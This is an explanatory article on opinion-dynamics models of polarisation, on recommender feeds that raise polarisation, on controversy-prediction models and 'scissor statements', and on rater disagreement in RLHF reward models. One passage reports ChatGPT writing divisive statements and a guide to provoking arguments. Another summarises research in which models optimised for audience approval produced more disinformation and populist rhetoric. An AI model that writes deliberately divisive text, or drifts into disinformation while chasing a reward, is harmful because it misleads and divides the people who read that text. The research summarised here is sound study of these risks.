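Random-walk controversy depends only on who retweets whom, so it cannot show whether changing a network would also change what people think. To study that, most researchers in this field use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. The model gives a surprising result when a platform adjusts its feed to show users less that they disagree with.

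Each person in the model has two opinions on a question. The innate opinion is what they would think without anyone else's influence, and it never changes. The expressed opinion is what other people see. At each step, each person's new expressed opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion, with weight 1, and their neighbours' expressed opinions, each weighted by the strength of the tie. On a social network, the strength of a tie could represent how often one user's posts appear in the other's feed.

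In symbols, person *i* has innate opinion *s*ᵢ and expressed opinion *z*ᵢ, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between *i* and *j*:

new *z*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*z*ⱼ) / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ)

The sums run over all of person *i*'s neighbours. If someone has an innate opinion of 1 and only one neighbour, who expresses 0, and the tie between them has strength 3, that person will next express (1 + 0)/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

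After enough steps, the expressed opinions settle at an equilibrium. They usually still differ, because each person keeps giving weight to their own innate opinion. In an older model by Morris DeGroot, which has no innate opinions, everyone in a connected network ends up agreeing.

### Polarisation, disagreement and internal conflict

Three quantities describe the equilibrium:

- Polarisation, *P*, is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion, Σ(*z*ᵢ − average)². This is the variance multiplied by the number of people.
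- Neighbour disagreement, *D*, is the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)² over all ties.
- Internal conflict, *I*, is the sum of the squared distances between people's expressed and innate opinions, Σ(*z*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)².

Polarisation is measured across everyone, while neighbour disagreement is measured only between people who share a tie. *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (Li and Zhao, 2021) illustrates the difference with six people, three with an innate opinion of 0 and three with 1. If ties join only like-minded people, disagreement is 0 but polarisation is 1.5, the highest possible for this group. If the same number of ties join people with opposite opinions instead, polarisation falls and disagreement rises.

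At equilibrium, the three quantities obey an identity that Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, call a conservation law:

*P* + 2*D* + *I* = constant

The constant is the polarisation of the innate opinions, so changing the ties cannot alter it.

The proof is short. At equilibrium the update rule leaves every opinion where it is, and rearranging it gives *s*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ). Now measure all opinions from their average, which is the same for innate and expressed opinions. Writing *s*ᵢ as *z*ᵢ + (*s*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ), squaring it and adding up over everyone gives

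Σ*s*ᵢ² = Σ*z*ᵢ² + 2Σ*z*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ) + Σ(*s*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)²

The first term on the right is *P* and the last is *I*. Each tie appears twice in the middle term, once from each end, and the two parts add up to *w*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)², so the middle term is 2*D*.

### Two people with opposite opinions

Suppose two people have innate opinions of 1 and −1 and a tie of strength *w*. At equilibrium they express 1/(1 + 2*w*) and −1/(1 + 2*w*), so

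*P* = 2/(1 + 2*w*)² and *D* = 4*w*/(1 + 2*w*)²

| Tie strength | Expressed opinions | Polarisation | Disagreement | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 2 | ±0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

Polarisation always falls as the tie between two people gets stronger, but disagreement rises until the strength reaches 1/2 and then falls. Disagreement is low when the tie is weak because the two people rarely encounter each other's opinions, and low when it is strong because their opinions are close together. A platform can therefore reduce disagreement by strengthening the tie or by cutting it. Cutting it is a causal failure under Goodhart's law, because it improves the measure but raises polarisation by moving the two people's opinions further apart.

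A feed that treats people's current opinions as fixed will always weaken the tie between them, because that is the only way it can lower disagreement. Suppose the tie's strength, *w*, is 1, so the two people express 1/3 and −1/3. Disagreement is *w* × (2/3)², or 0.44. If the platform allows changes of up to 20%, the feed reduces *w* to 0.8, which would cut disagreement to 0.36 if opinions stayed fixed. But the two people now influence each other less and drift back towards their innate opinions, so disagreement rises to 0.47. To bring it below 0.44 by weakening the tie, the feed has to reduce *w* to less than 0.25, and by then polarisation has quadrupled.

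If the feed accounted for the change in opinions, it would strengthen the tie to 1.2 instead. Disagreement would fall to 0.42 and polarisation from 0.22 to 0.17. But if the tie started at 0.3, even this feed would weaken it, because the lowest disagreement within the same 20% limit is at a strength of 0.24.

In a larger network, a feed that treats opinions as fixed can never lower the sum of polarisation and disagreement. When the feed changes the ties, it lowers *D* and leaves *I* unchanged. When people then adjust their opinions, *D* + *I* falls further, because the equilibrium opinions minimise this sum. The identity means that *P* + *D* must rise by the total fall in *D* + *I*. So if the feed reduces disagreement, polarisation rises by more than disagreement falls.

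Chitra and Musco give a different explanation, that people's averaging maximises *P* + *D*, which is mistaken. For two people with a tie of strength 1, *P* + *D* is 0.67 at equilibrium but would be 6 if they expressed their innate opinions.

### Simulations on Reddit and Twitter networks

Chitra and Musco tested such a feed on two small networks. One had 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election, and users were connected if they had interacted. The other had 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum. Two people were connected if they had both posted in at least two of the same other subreddits, whether or not they had read each other's posts.

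The simulation alternates between the users and the feed. The users' opinions reach equilibrium, the feed changes the ties to minimise disagreement given those opinions, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes. Chitra and Musco restricted the feed in two ways, since otherwise it would simply cut every tie:

1. Each user's ties must keep the same total strength, as if the user spent the same amount of time on the site. The feed can therefore weaken a tie only by strengthening others.
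2. The squared changes in tie strength, added up over the network, must not exceed *ε*² times the sum of the squared original strengths. Here *ε* is the change limit. If all ties start out equally strong, a limit of 0.5 lets the feed remove at most a quarter of them.

At a change limit of 0.5, polarisation rose by a factor of about 700 on Reddit and 60 on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement also rose whenever the limit was below 0.7, even though Chitra and Musco had designed the feed to reduce it. The two-person example suggests this could happen if most ties start out on the strong side of the peak, where small cuts in tie strength increase disagreement and only large cuts bring it below its starting point.

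These figures come from the June 2019 preprint and depend heavily on the change limit. In the preprint's introduction, the rise is more than 40-fold when the feed changes 40% of the total tie strength. In workshop slides, Chitra and Musco highlight a 200-fold rise on Reddit and a 30-fold rise on Twitter, without stating the limit. The published version appeared in 2020 as *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization*.

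Later accounts differ on whether disagreement fell. Li and Zhao write that it fell as the limit rose. Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design* that, according to the published version, the feed sometimes fails to reduce disagreement. When they ran Chitra and Musco's code, with small changes, on the Reddit network at a limit of 0.2, disagreement rose by 41%.

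### How large is a 700-fold rise?

The 700-fold rise in polarisation mostly reflects how close to consensus the network was at the start. The identity implies that polarisation can never exceed that of the innate opinions, so it can grow 700-fold only if it starts at 1/700 of that maximum or less.

Chitra and Musco call this starting point "fragile consensus" and analyse it with a random network of two equal-sized communities. Everyone in one community has an innate opinion of 1, and everyone in the other has −1. In a simplified version, everyone has the average ties. If each person's ties to the other community have total strength *c*, the expressed opinions are ±1/(1 + 2*c*), as in the two-person example. Ties within a community make no difference, because its members already agree.

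People with ten ties of strength 1 to the other side express opinions of ±0.048. If the feed removes five of those ties, they express ±0.091 and polarisation rises by a factor of 3.6, though hardly anyone would notice the change on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing all ten raises polarisation by a factor of 441 and returns everyone to ±1. The increase in the same network can therefore be modest or enormous, depending on how many of the last few ties the feed removes.

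The model also cannot make a population more polarised than it would be if nobody had any contact. When people appear to radicalise in the simulations, they are returning to opinions they held all along. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the concern that feeds push people towards views they would never have formed alone.

The innate opinions are doubtful. Software estimated the sentiment of each user's posts, and Chitra and Musco took the average as the user's expressed opinion. They then ran the model backwards to find the innate opinions that would have produced these averages, and cut off any values beyond −1 or 1. Running the model backwards magnifies errors. The Reddit users had about 32 ties each on average. If each tie has a strength of 1, an error of 0.03 in such a user's sentiment score shifts their estimated innate opinion by about 1, enough to make a moderate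 look like an extremist. When the feed then cuts that user's ties, their expressed opinion in the model moves towards this mistaken extreme. Some of the rise in polarisation could therefore come from noise in the sentiment scores.

### A fix that mostly stops the feed from doing anything

Chitra and Musco proposed adding a penalty to the feed's objective, proportional to the sum of the squared tie strengths. Because each user's total tie strength is fixed, this sum is smallest when the total is spread evenly. For a total of 10, ten ties of strength 1 have a sum of squares of 10, while two ties of strength 5 have a sum of 50. The penalty therefore discourages concentrating a user's attention on a few like-minded people. The slides compare the penalty to showing people a random story from a random friend.

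With the penalty, polarisation rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5% at any change limit. Chitra and Musco present the 5% figure as good news for the platform, which gives up so little. But the feed was meant to reduce disagreement, and the platform would have done better by leaving the ties alone.

Kühne and colleagues found in 2025 that the method "still struggles to reduce disagreement". They built an alternative that calculates how changing the ties will affect people's equilibrium opinions. They then compared the three feeds on the Reddit network with a change limit of 0.2.

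| Feed | Polarisation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Treats opinions as fixed | +128.7% | +41.4% |
| Treats opinions as fixed, with the penalty | −0.7% | +0.3% |
| Anticipates how opinions will change | −40.2% | −21.5% |

The feed that anticipated how people would respond mainly strengthened ties between people on opposite sides of the average and weakened ties between people on the same side. The original feed did the reverse. Both had the same objective and limits, so on this network the harm came from ignoring how people respond, not from trying to reduce disagreement. A real platform could easily make the same error, for example by training its feed on the posts people like today without modelling how those posts will change them.

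A real platform might not be able to copy the better feed. Calculating it requires everyone's innate opinion and a correct model of influence, whereas the original feed requires only current opinions. Users might also leave a site that keeps showing them people they disagree with, even if the model predicts that they will eventually agree more.

### Adding polarisation and disagreement together

Many researchers avoid the trade-off by minimising the sum of polarisation and disagreement, an index from *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (2017). *Do Stubborn Users Always Cause More Polarization and Disagreement?* (2024) gives the usual reason, that reducing one often increases the other. In the two-person example, the index is 2/(1 + 2*w*). It falls as the tie gets stronger, so a platform cannot lower it by disconnecting people.

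The index gives its two parts equal weight partly for convenience. Li and Zhao explain that, with a fixed total tie strength, finding the ties that minimise the index is a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This no longer holds if the weights differ. But the weighting can also change whether a new tie counts as helpful or harmful. If disagreement counts three times as much as polarisation, a new tie of strength 0.1 between our two people raises the index from 2 to 2.22, so introducing them would count as harmful.

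Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, use the equally weighted index to argue that recommendation algorithms may cause less conflict than people think. They prove that adding a link never raises the index. A new link of strength 1 between *i* and *j* changes it by

−(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)² / (1 + *r*)

where *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the opinions before the link and *r* is a measure of how far apart the two people are in the network. For two people with no ties at all, *r* is 2. Linking our pair therefore changes the index by −4/3, from 2 to 2/3. Disagreement alone rises from 0 to 0.44, but polarisation falls by much more.

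The formula favours links between people who express different opinions but are already close in the network. Friend recommendations also tend to join people who are already close, because users are more likely to accept those suggestions. So the links people want can overlap with the links that reduce the index.

Wang and Kleinberg tested how far accurate link recommendations also reduce the index. They hid 100 real links in each of the Reddit and Twitter networks and mixed them with up to ten times as many false ones. Twelve recommendation methods then tried to pick out the real links, and only the real links a method found counted towards reducing the index. One method, based on a neural network, achieved at best 95% of the largest possible reduction on Reddit, while another, based on the share of friends two users have in common, mostly stayed below 20%. Some, but not all, of the more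 accurate methods also reduced the index more. A thirteenth method ignored accuracy and only minimised the index. It found the fewest real links but usually reduced the index most, because the few it found each reduced it a lot.

These results are consistent with Chitra and Musco's because the two papers make different assumptions about attention. Wang and Kleinberg only add links, so by their theorem even the worst recommender cannot raise the index. In Chitra and Musco's simulations, users have a fixed amount of attention, so seeing more of one person's posts means seeing fewer of another's. The theorem also implies that weakening a tie never lowers the index, so whether a new friend lowers it overall depends on whose posts the friend's posts displace.

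Wang and Kleinberg also point out that, paradoxically, any change to the network that lowers the index, *P* + *D*, makes people in the model unhappier by the same amount. Earlier work had measured their unhappiness as *D* + *I*, the strain of disagreeing with friends plus the strain of expressing something other than one's innate opinion. By the identity, the index and unhappiness add up to a constant. In the two-person example, raising the tie strength from 1 to 2 lowers the index from 0.67 to 0.40 and raises unhappiness from 1.33 to 1.60.

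The paradox depends on counting every departure from an innate opinion as a harm. That makes sense if people are hiding their real views to fit in, but not if a friend has persuaded them. The model has only one number for a person's expressed opinion, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases. A platform that lowered the index could be helping people understand each other or pressuring them to conform.

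### Attackers who want more disagreement

Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, use the same model to study an attacker who takes over *k* people's accounts to raise polarisation or disagreement. The attacker can change those people's innate opinions but not the ties in the network. Polarisation and disagreement are both convex in a person's innate opinion, so on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker's best choice for each account it changes is always 0 or 1.

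Chen and Rácz prove that taking over *k* accounts can raise polarisation by at most 3*k*. For the 556 Reddit users, polarisation on this scale cannot exceed 139, so taking over ten accounts could in theory raise it by up to about a fifth of that maximum. In simulations on the Reddit and Twitter networks and on artificial ones, the increase was almost always proportional to the number of accounts taken over. The most effective attack required knowing everyone's opinions and ties, but taking over the accounts of people with average opinions and making those opinions extreme often worked nearly as well.

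Chen and Rácz also describe a similar paper in which the attack is closer to a propaganda campaign than to a hack. Everyone starts out in agreement, and the attacker can shift all the innate opinions, up to a limit on the total size of the shifts.

### Do people behave like the model?

The Friedkin-Johnsen model assumes that people always move towards their neighbours' opinions. *Towards Consensus* (2022) calls the experimental evidence for this "inconclusive and contextual", and cites the experiment by Bail's team, in which exposure to opposing views could make people more polarised. If opponents push each other away, Kühne and colleagues' feed would increase polarisation by strengthening the ties between them.

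Wang and Kleinberg defend the model as the only one of its kind with predictions confirmed by a sustained series of experiments on people. But according to *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022), that validation covers small and medium-sized groups. It may not carry over to a feed that mixes friends, strangers and news outlets.

One experiment tested the assumption more directly by measuring people's opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals before and after they read arguments from different ideological positions. IAST's *Should we burst our filter bubbles?* reports that people moved towards the views they read, depending on how similar they thought the source's ideology was to their own. There was weak evidence that they moved away, but only when the disagreement was very large. This broadly supports the model for ordinary disagreements,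 but polarisation researchers worry most about very large ones.

Experiments with news feeds give mixed results. In *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, Ludwig, Nikolajevic and colleagues report evidence from two experiments, in Germany and the United States, that ideology-based news recommendations increase polarisation. But when researchers reduced the like-minded content in Facebook feeds around the 2020 US election, political polarisation did not fall. If the 700-fold rise in the Reddit simulation were a realistic guide to the size of the effect, the researchers should have easily detected a fall.

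The simulations also use very little data. Chitra and Musco, Wang and Kleinberg, and Chen and Rácz all used the same Reddit and Twitter networks, and Kühne and colleagues used the Reddit one for their comparison. *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion* (2024) released a network of more than 27,000 users with known opinions, about 50 times as many as the largest earlier public dataset.

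Real users choose whom to follow, and may choose differently when the feed changes. *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* analyses this with an economic model in which algorithms also affect how many friends people follow and how good the posts are. Algorithms that match posts to users' tastes increase the polarisation of what people read if the network stays fixed, but the effect is less clear when people can change whom they follow in response.

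## Models trained to recognise or write controversial text

A vote formula can score a post only after people have voted on it. A model that predicts the score from the text could rate a post before anyone sees it, and a generator could then write posts to maximise the predicted score. In his 2018 short story *Sort By Controversial*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined what might happen if this worked perfectly.

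In the story, programmers at an advertising start-up train a neural network to predict which Reddit posts will rank as controversial, then run it in reverse to write new ones. On the company's private forum, it produces a statement about how to design their software. Two of the programmers find it obviously true, and two find it obviously false. They argue for five hours, until their boss fires the two who agree with it. He is later arrested for trying to beat one of them up, and the company collapses.

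The programmers call this a "Scissor statement". It seems trivially true or trivially false to anyone who reads it alone, and causes harm when they discuss it with someone who disagrees. LessWrong's *scissors statements* page defines the term as a sentence chosen to start "incendiary disagreements" about a subject on which people hold strong, opposing views.

As a thought experiment, the story depends on three assumptions:

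1. Reddit's controversy score measures how deeply a statement divides people.
2. A model can learn to predict that score from the text alone.
3. The statement with the highest predicted score is the one that would really divide people most.

### Split votes and hostility

The fight in the story has three people on one side and two on the other. If all five had voted, Reddit's formula would have given the statement a score of about 2.9, whereas a vote of 50 to 50 on whether gift cards make good presents scores 100. The formula uses only the number of votes on each side, so it doesn't measure whether people stop speaking to each other over the disagreement.

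(Alexander's narrator describes the score as the number of votes multiplied by their balance. Under that rule, a vote of 900 to 100 would score 111, more than the evenly split vote on gift cards, and a network would mostly learn which posts attract votes. In Reddit's published code, balance is an exponent.)

Seckin and colleagues also separated disagreement from hostility, using real Reddit posts. They trained one small language model to estimate whether people would argue about a post, and another to estimate how toxic the replies would be, for example how many insults and personal attacks they would contain. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.48, so posts expected to cause more argument tended to be expected to draw more toxic replies, but with many exceptions. Posts on student loan forgiveness, marijuana and vegetarianism were among those rated controversial but fairly civil. Posts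 on abortion and the January 6 riot were rated high for both controversy and toxicity.

In the same data, only 8% of posts were toxic, but 53% received at least one toxic comment. Among controversial posts, those that asked more questions tended to get less toxic replies, while those with more "name-calling" tended to get more toxic ones. But Seckin and colleagues measured name-calling by the share of words that were proper nouns, so a neutral post about two senators would count as name-calling.

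The evidence on anger is mixed. In *Anger Breeds Controversy* (2023), Chen, He and colleagues compared comments that Reddit had marked as controversial with other comments in 90 popular subreddits. On average, the marked comments expressed more anger and less joy and admiration. The difference was largest in subreddits such as r/Music and r/Art, and smaller in r/politics. Anger also tended to rise later in a thread, after a marked comment. But this finding comes from comparing earlier and later parts of the same threads, and anger might rise in long threads anyway.

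Wang and colleagues, who compiled the *ControversialQA* dataset from r/AskReddit, found that sentiment was little help in recognising controversial answers. They tested versions of a language model already trained to detect sentiment, offensive language, irony, hate or emotion, and each did slightly worse than the ordinary version.

These findings are compatible, because controversial comments can be angrier on average even if anger is a poor guide to any single comment. Chen and colleagues did find that emotions improved their predictions, but they added them to a model that otherwise used only the number and timing of comments. A model given the full text may already capture the information that emotions provide.

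### How much can a model predict from the text?

*ControversialQA* contains 9,952 questions, each with its top-ranked answer and its most controversial one. Wang and colleagues tested several language models on it, and the best was RoBERTa-large, from 2019. It had an F1 score of 74.8 out of 100 when deciding whether a single answer was controversial. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are controversial with the share of controversial answers that are flagged. Half of the answers were controversial, so a model that flagged every answer would have scored 66.7 on the usual version of F1.

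RoBERTa-large's F1 rose to 86.8 when it saw both answers to a question and had to choose the controversial one. Most of this improvement is statistically expected. If a model's scores are normally distributed and it is right about 75% of the time on single answers, it should be right about 83% of the time when it picks the higher-scoring of two. This is because it can compare the two scores instead of relying on a cutoff that works for every question.

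RoBERTa-large made some strange mistakes. Among answers to a question about which conspiracy theory people firmly believed, it rated a claim that the bakery chain Cinnabon vents its ovens into food courts as more controversial than a claim that 9/11 was an inside job. Its F1 for single answers also fell on other forums, to 70.0 on r/AskMen and 66.5 on r/AskWomen. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to gender, but the forums also differ in their subjects and customs.

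Hessel and Lee obtained similar results for posts. In each of six subreddits, they tried to distinguish the posts they had labelled controversial from the least disputed quarter. They left out the middle half, which would have been harder to classify. Their best text-only models were right 64.5% to 68% of the time, depending on the subreddit, compared with 50% for guessing.

Information from outside the post improved the predictions. On r/AskMen, adding the date and time of posting raised accuracy from 63.9% to 68.1%. Adding up to three hours of early comments significantly improved predictions in five of the six subreddits, and on r/AskMen the first 15 minutes of comments were enough. Most of this gain came from what the commenters wrote, not from how quickly they replied. Moderators can use this outside information, which a model that generates posts cannot include in the text.

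The predictors were also specific to each community. One trained on the first hour of comments from r/AskWomen was right only 55.8% of the time on r/AskMen, compared with 65.6% for one trained on r/AskMen itself. The phrase "my parents" was a sign of controversy on r/personalfinance, where it appeared in posts about living with them, but a sign of agreement on r/relationships, where people wrote about their parents' divorce. Alexander's programmers train their network on all of Reddit and then use it on their own small forum, which is the kind of transfer that worked badly in these tests.

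These models are old, and a current one would probably do better. But the votes also depend on things no model can learn from the text, such as who is online when a post appears. Hessel and Lee cite experiments in which other people's early opinions could outweigh an item's content.

Seckin and colleagues' controversy model seems much more accurate. In a test on 250 Reddit posts, it scored a controversial post higher than an uncontroversial one 90% of the time. But its task was easier. The researchers had used only the text to label each post by whether people were likely to argue about its topic, so the model had the same information as the labellers and did not have to predict votes. A text-only model can therefore learn which subjects people argue about, but predicting whether a particular post will split the votes is much harder.

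### Most posts are not controversial

Tests in which half the posts are controversial make a predictor look more useful than it would be on a real forum. In *Topo Goes Political*, Arun, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected posts from seven Indian political subreddits and kept the natural proportions, with about 11% of the labelled posts controversial (2,112 of 18,462). Their best method for these proportions combined Hessel and Lee's features with a description of the loops in the network of who replied to whom. Its F1 was 74 when half of the test posts were controversial, but 45 at the natural proportions.

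A predictor's F1 can fall this much without the predictor getting worse. Suppose it flags 75% of controversial posts and 25% of the others. On 500 controversial posts and 500 others, its F1 is 75. On 1,000 posts of which 114 are controversial, it correctly flags about 86 and wrongly flags about 222, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong and its F1 drops to 41.

False alarms are an even bigger problem for a generator, because very few of the sentences it could write would split a population in half. If only one in 1,000 did, the same predictor would wrongly flag about 333 sentences for every one it flagged correctly.

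### What a generator would exploit

A developer can use a model that predicts controversy to produce controversial text. They can have a generator write many statements and keep the one with the highest predicted score, or train the generator with that score as a reward. Both methods favour statements that the predictor mistakenly scores as controversial, as well as those that really are.

Suppose a generator writes a million statements, and their predicted and real controversy scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The top-ranked statement will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on the predicted score, but on average only about 2.4 on the real one. Someone who could measure real controversy directly would do equally well by picking the most controversial of 80 statements.

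The ranking of the top statements would also be unreliable. In the story, the programmers pick the network's tenth-ranked statement for a forum about Mozambique, to avoid doing too much damage. Under the assumptions above, there is about a 40% chance that the tenth statement is actually more divisive than the first.

This calculation covers only the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Training a generator on the predicted score could produce larger errors, because the generator may move towards text unlike anything in the predictor's training data. None of the controversy-prediction studies trained a generator this way, but their labels suggest what such a generator could exploit.

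| Predictor | What it learned to tell apart | How a generator could get a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A question's most controversial answer and its top-ranked answer | Write something that everyone dislikes |
| Hessel and Lee | The most and least disputed posts in one subreddit | Use locally disputed words, such as "crossfit" on r/Fitness |
| Seckin and colleagues | Topics that people would and would not argue about | Name as many disputed topics as possible |

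The first of these could happen because *ControversialQA* has no examples of answers that nearly everyone rejected. A predictor trained on it learns what a popular answer looks like, and might give a high controversy score to anything that looks different, including spam.

None of these tricks would produce a statement that half the readers find obviously true and the other half find obviously false. Vote totals are a poor way to learn what such a statement looks like because they do not record how certain the voters were.

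### Asking ChatGPT for scissor statements

The LessWrong post *Real Life Sort by Controversial* describes a simpler approach, which was to ask ChatGPT for scissor statements. The poster used the free version, probably GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. ChatGPT summarised Alexander's story and then wrote a guide to starting arguments, which recommended emotional language, absolute claims and accusations of hypocrisy. It then wrote statements about ten subjects, including gun control, abortion and immigration.

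The member repeatedly asked for more personal or upsetting versions. ChatGPT added anecdotes about friends and relatives, but the claims hardly changed. It also wrote a set of claims for LessWrong readers, on subjects such as cryonics and the risks of AI. One reader already agreed with most of these, apart from their hostile tone.

Other readers objected that ChatGPT had just taken a side in well-known controversies and used obnoxious language. One noticed that all the political statements supported the left-wing position. Another pointed out that the statements in Alexander's story don't look controversial at first, because each reader thinks the answer is obvious, as with the colours of The Dress. The member later spent an hour refining one statement and reported that it "didn't get much sharper".

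Familiar slogans may be closer to the statements in the story than these readers thought. When Alexander's fictional network uses data from all of Reddit, it also writes about US politics, and a slogan about abortion could easily split a national sample in half. On a mostly left-wing forum, though, left-wing slogans would get mostly upvotes and a low controversy score. Nobody collected votes on ChatGPT's statements, so it is unclear how divisive they were. ChatGPT also had no controversy score to optimise, so the attempt did not test the mechanism in the story.

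Some readers thought the member should not have tried to make something harmful, and one downvoted the post for it. Another was more concerned that ChatGPT had readily agreed to help, and concluded that its safety training worked only against harms its developers had specifically identified. The member replied that this depended on whether scissor statements were a real danger. Other readers thought ChatGPT should refuse even if the danger was uncertain. The same prompts also worked when someone tried them on GPT-4.

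### Training on a simulated audience

A generator could also learn from how an audience reacts to the statements it writes, which would expose some of the mistakes of a fixed predictor. Collecting reactions from people is slow and expensive, so researchers have used language models to simulate the audience.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements for US congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different personas, each of whom chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

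Training with text feedback made most of the messages more popular with the simulated audience. Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of the time. The table shows the share of messages in which GPT-4o found each type of harmful content, before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
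| Campaign statement uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media post contains disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media post encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. El and Zou highlight a 189% increase in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. The rate fell in Llama's posts. The rise in populist rhetoric was smaller but is more relevant to division. In one example, a statement that called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" before training was about opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterwards.

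El and Zou also tested sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The test did not include campaign statements or social media posts, so the models may have partly learned to match GPT-4o mini's preferences.

The experiment rewarded popularity. A message counted as a win whether 11 or all 20 of the simulated people preferred it, so the models gained nothing by dividing the audience. The increase in populist rhetoric suggests that attacking opponents can win a majority, at least with this audience.

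Someone could adapt the method to train for controversy by keeping the version that splits the audience most evenly. But when people choose between two versions, an even split may only mean that they see no difference. If 20 people chose at random, the vote would be 12 to 8 or closer about 74% of the time. Asking people whether they agree with a single statement, and how strongly they feel about it, would give a better reward.

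Even without such a reward, asking a model for more engaging text can make the text more divisive. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) found that more engaging news articles tended to be more polarising, and not only because some topics are both engaging and polarising. When a language model rewrote articles to make them more engaging, they also became more polarising. An editor who only wanted more readers could therefore publish more divisive news.

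## Disagreement among the human raters who train language models

Companies that develop language models pay human raters to compare answers, then train the model to write the kind that raters prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters often disagree about which answer is better, and the standard method reduces their disagreement to a single number.

### From comparisons to a reward

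The training has three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score, called its reward.
3. The language model learns to write answers that get a high reward.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the rewards *r* of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

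*P*(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If raters choose A with frequency *p*, the gap that fits their choices is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This gap is 0 when *p* is 50%, about 0.41 at 60% and about 2.2 at 90%.

Two different groups of raters could produce the gap of 0.41. In the first, everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A six times out of ten. In the second, 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the groups, because raters would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first group and every time in the second. But the reward model learns from pooled choices, which split 60–40 in both groups.

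The third step exaggerates the majority's preference. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the language model does best by giving A about 98% of the time. That hardly matters if raters are nearly indifferent, but if they form two blocs, 40% of them will almost never see the answer they want. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplification "preference collapse".

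Many developers also take a majority vote among the raters before training the reward model, so a 3–2 vote counts as much as a 5–0 vote.

### Training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways a reward model has no data on, such as their income or how they read the instructions, the model learns to rank answers by Borda score, the share of head-to-head comparisons each answer wins. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is compared equally often.

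The proof uses the fact that when the reward model fits the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the answer with more wins must have the higher reward.

Training therefore has the same known weaknesses as Borda elections. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. The table shows each answer's Borda score if the minority ranks honestly and if it pretends to like A least.

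| Ranking the minority reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (honest) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The minority gets B the highest reward by misreporting, although A still beats each of the others by 60 to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to choose an answer that wins every head-to-head comparison as a flaw of current training methods. Hired raters have little reason to misreport, but an organised group of users might when giving feedback on political answers. The developer also affects the result by choosing which answers to compare. If it had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won however the minority answered.

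A Borda count also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose an answer that mentions the grant leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% twenty units better off. On average, users gain 3.2 units. But the raters vote 80 to 20 against the answer, so its reward is 1.39 lower than that of an answer that leaves the grant out.

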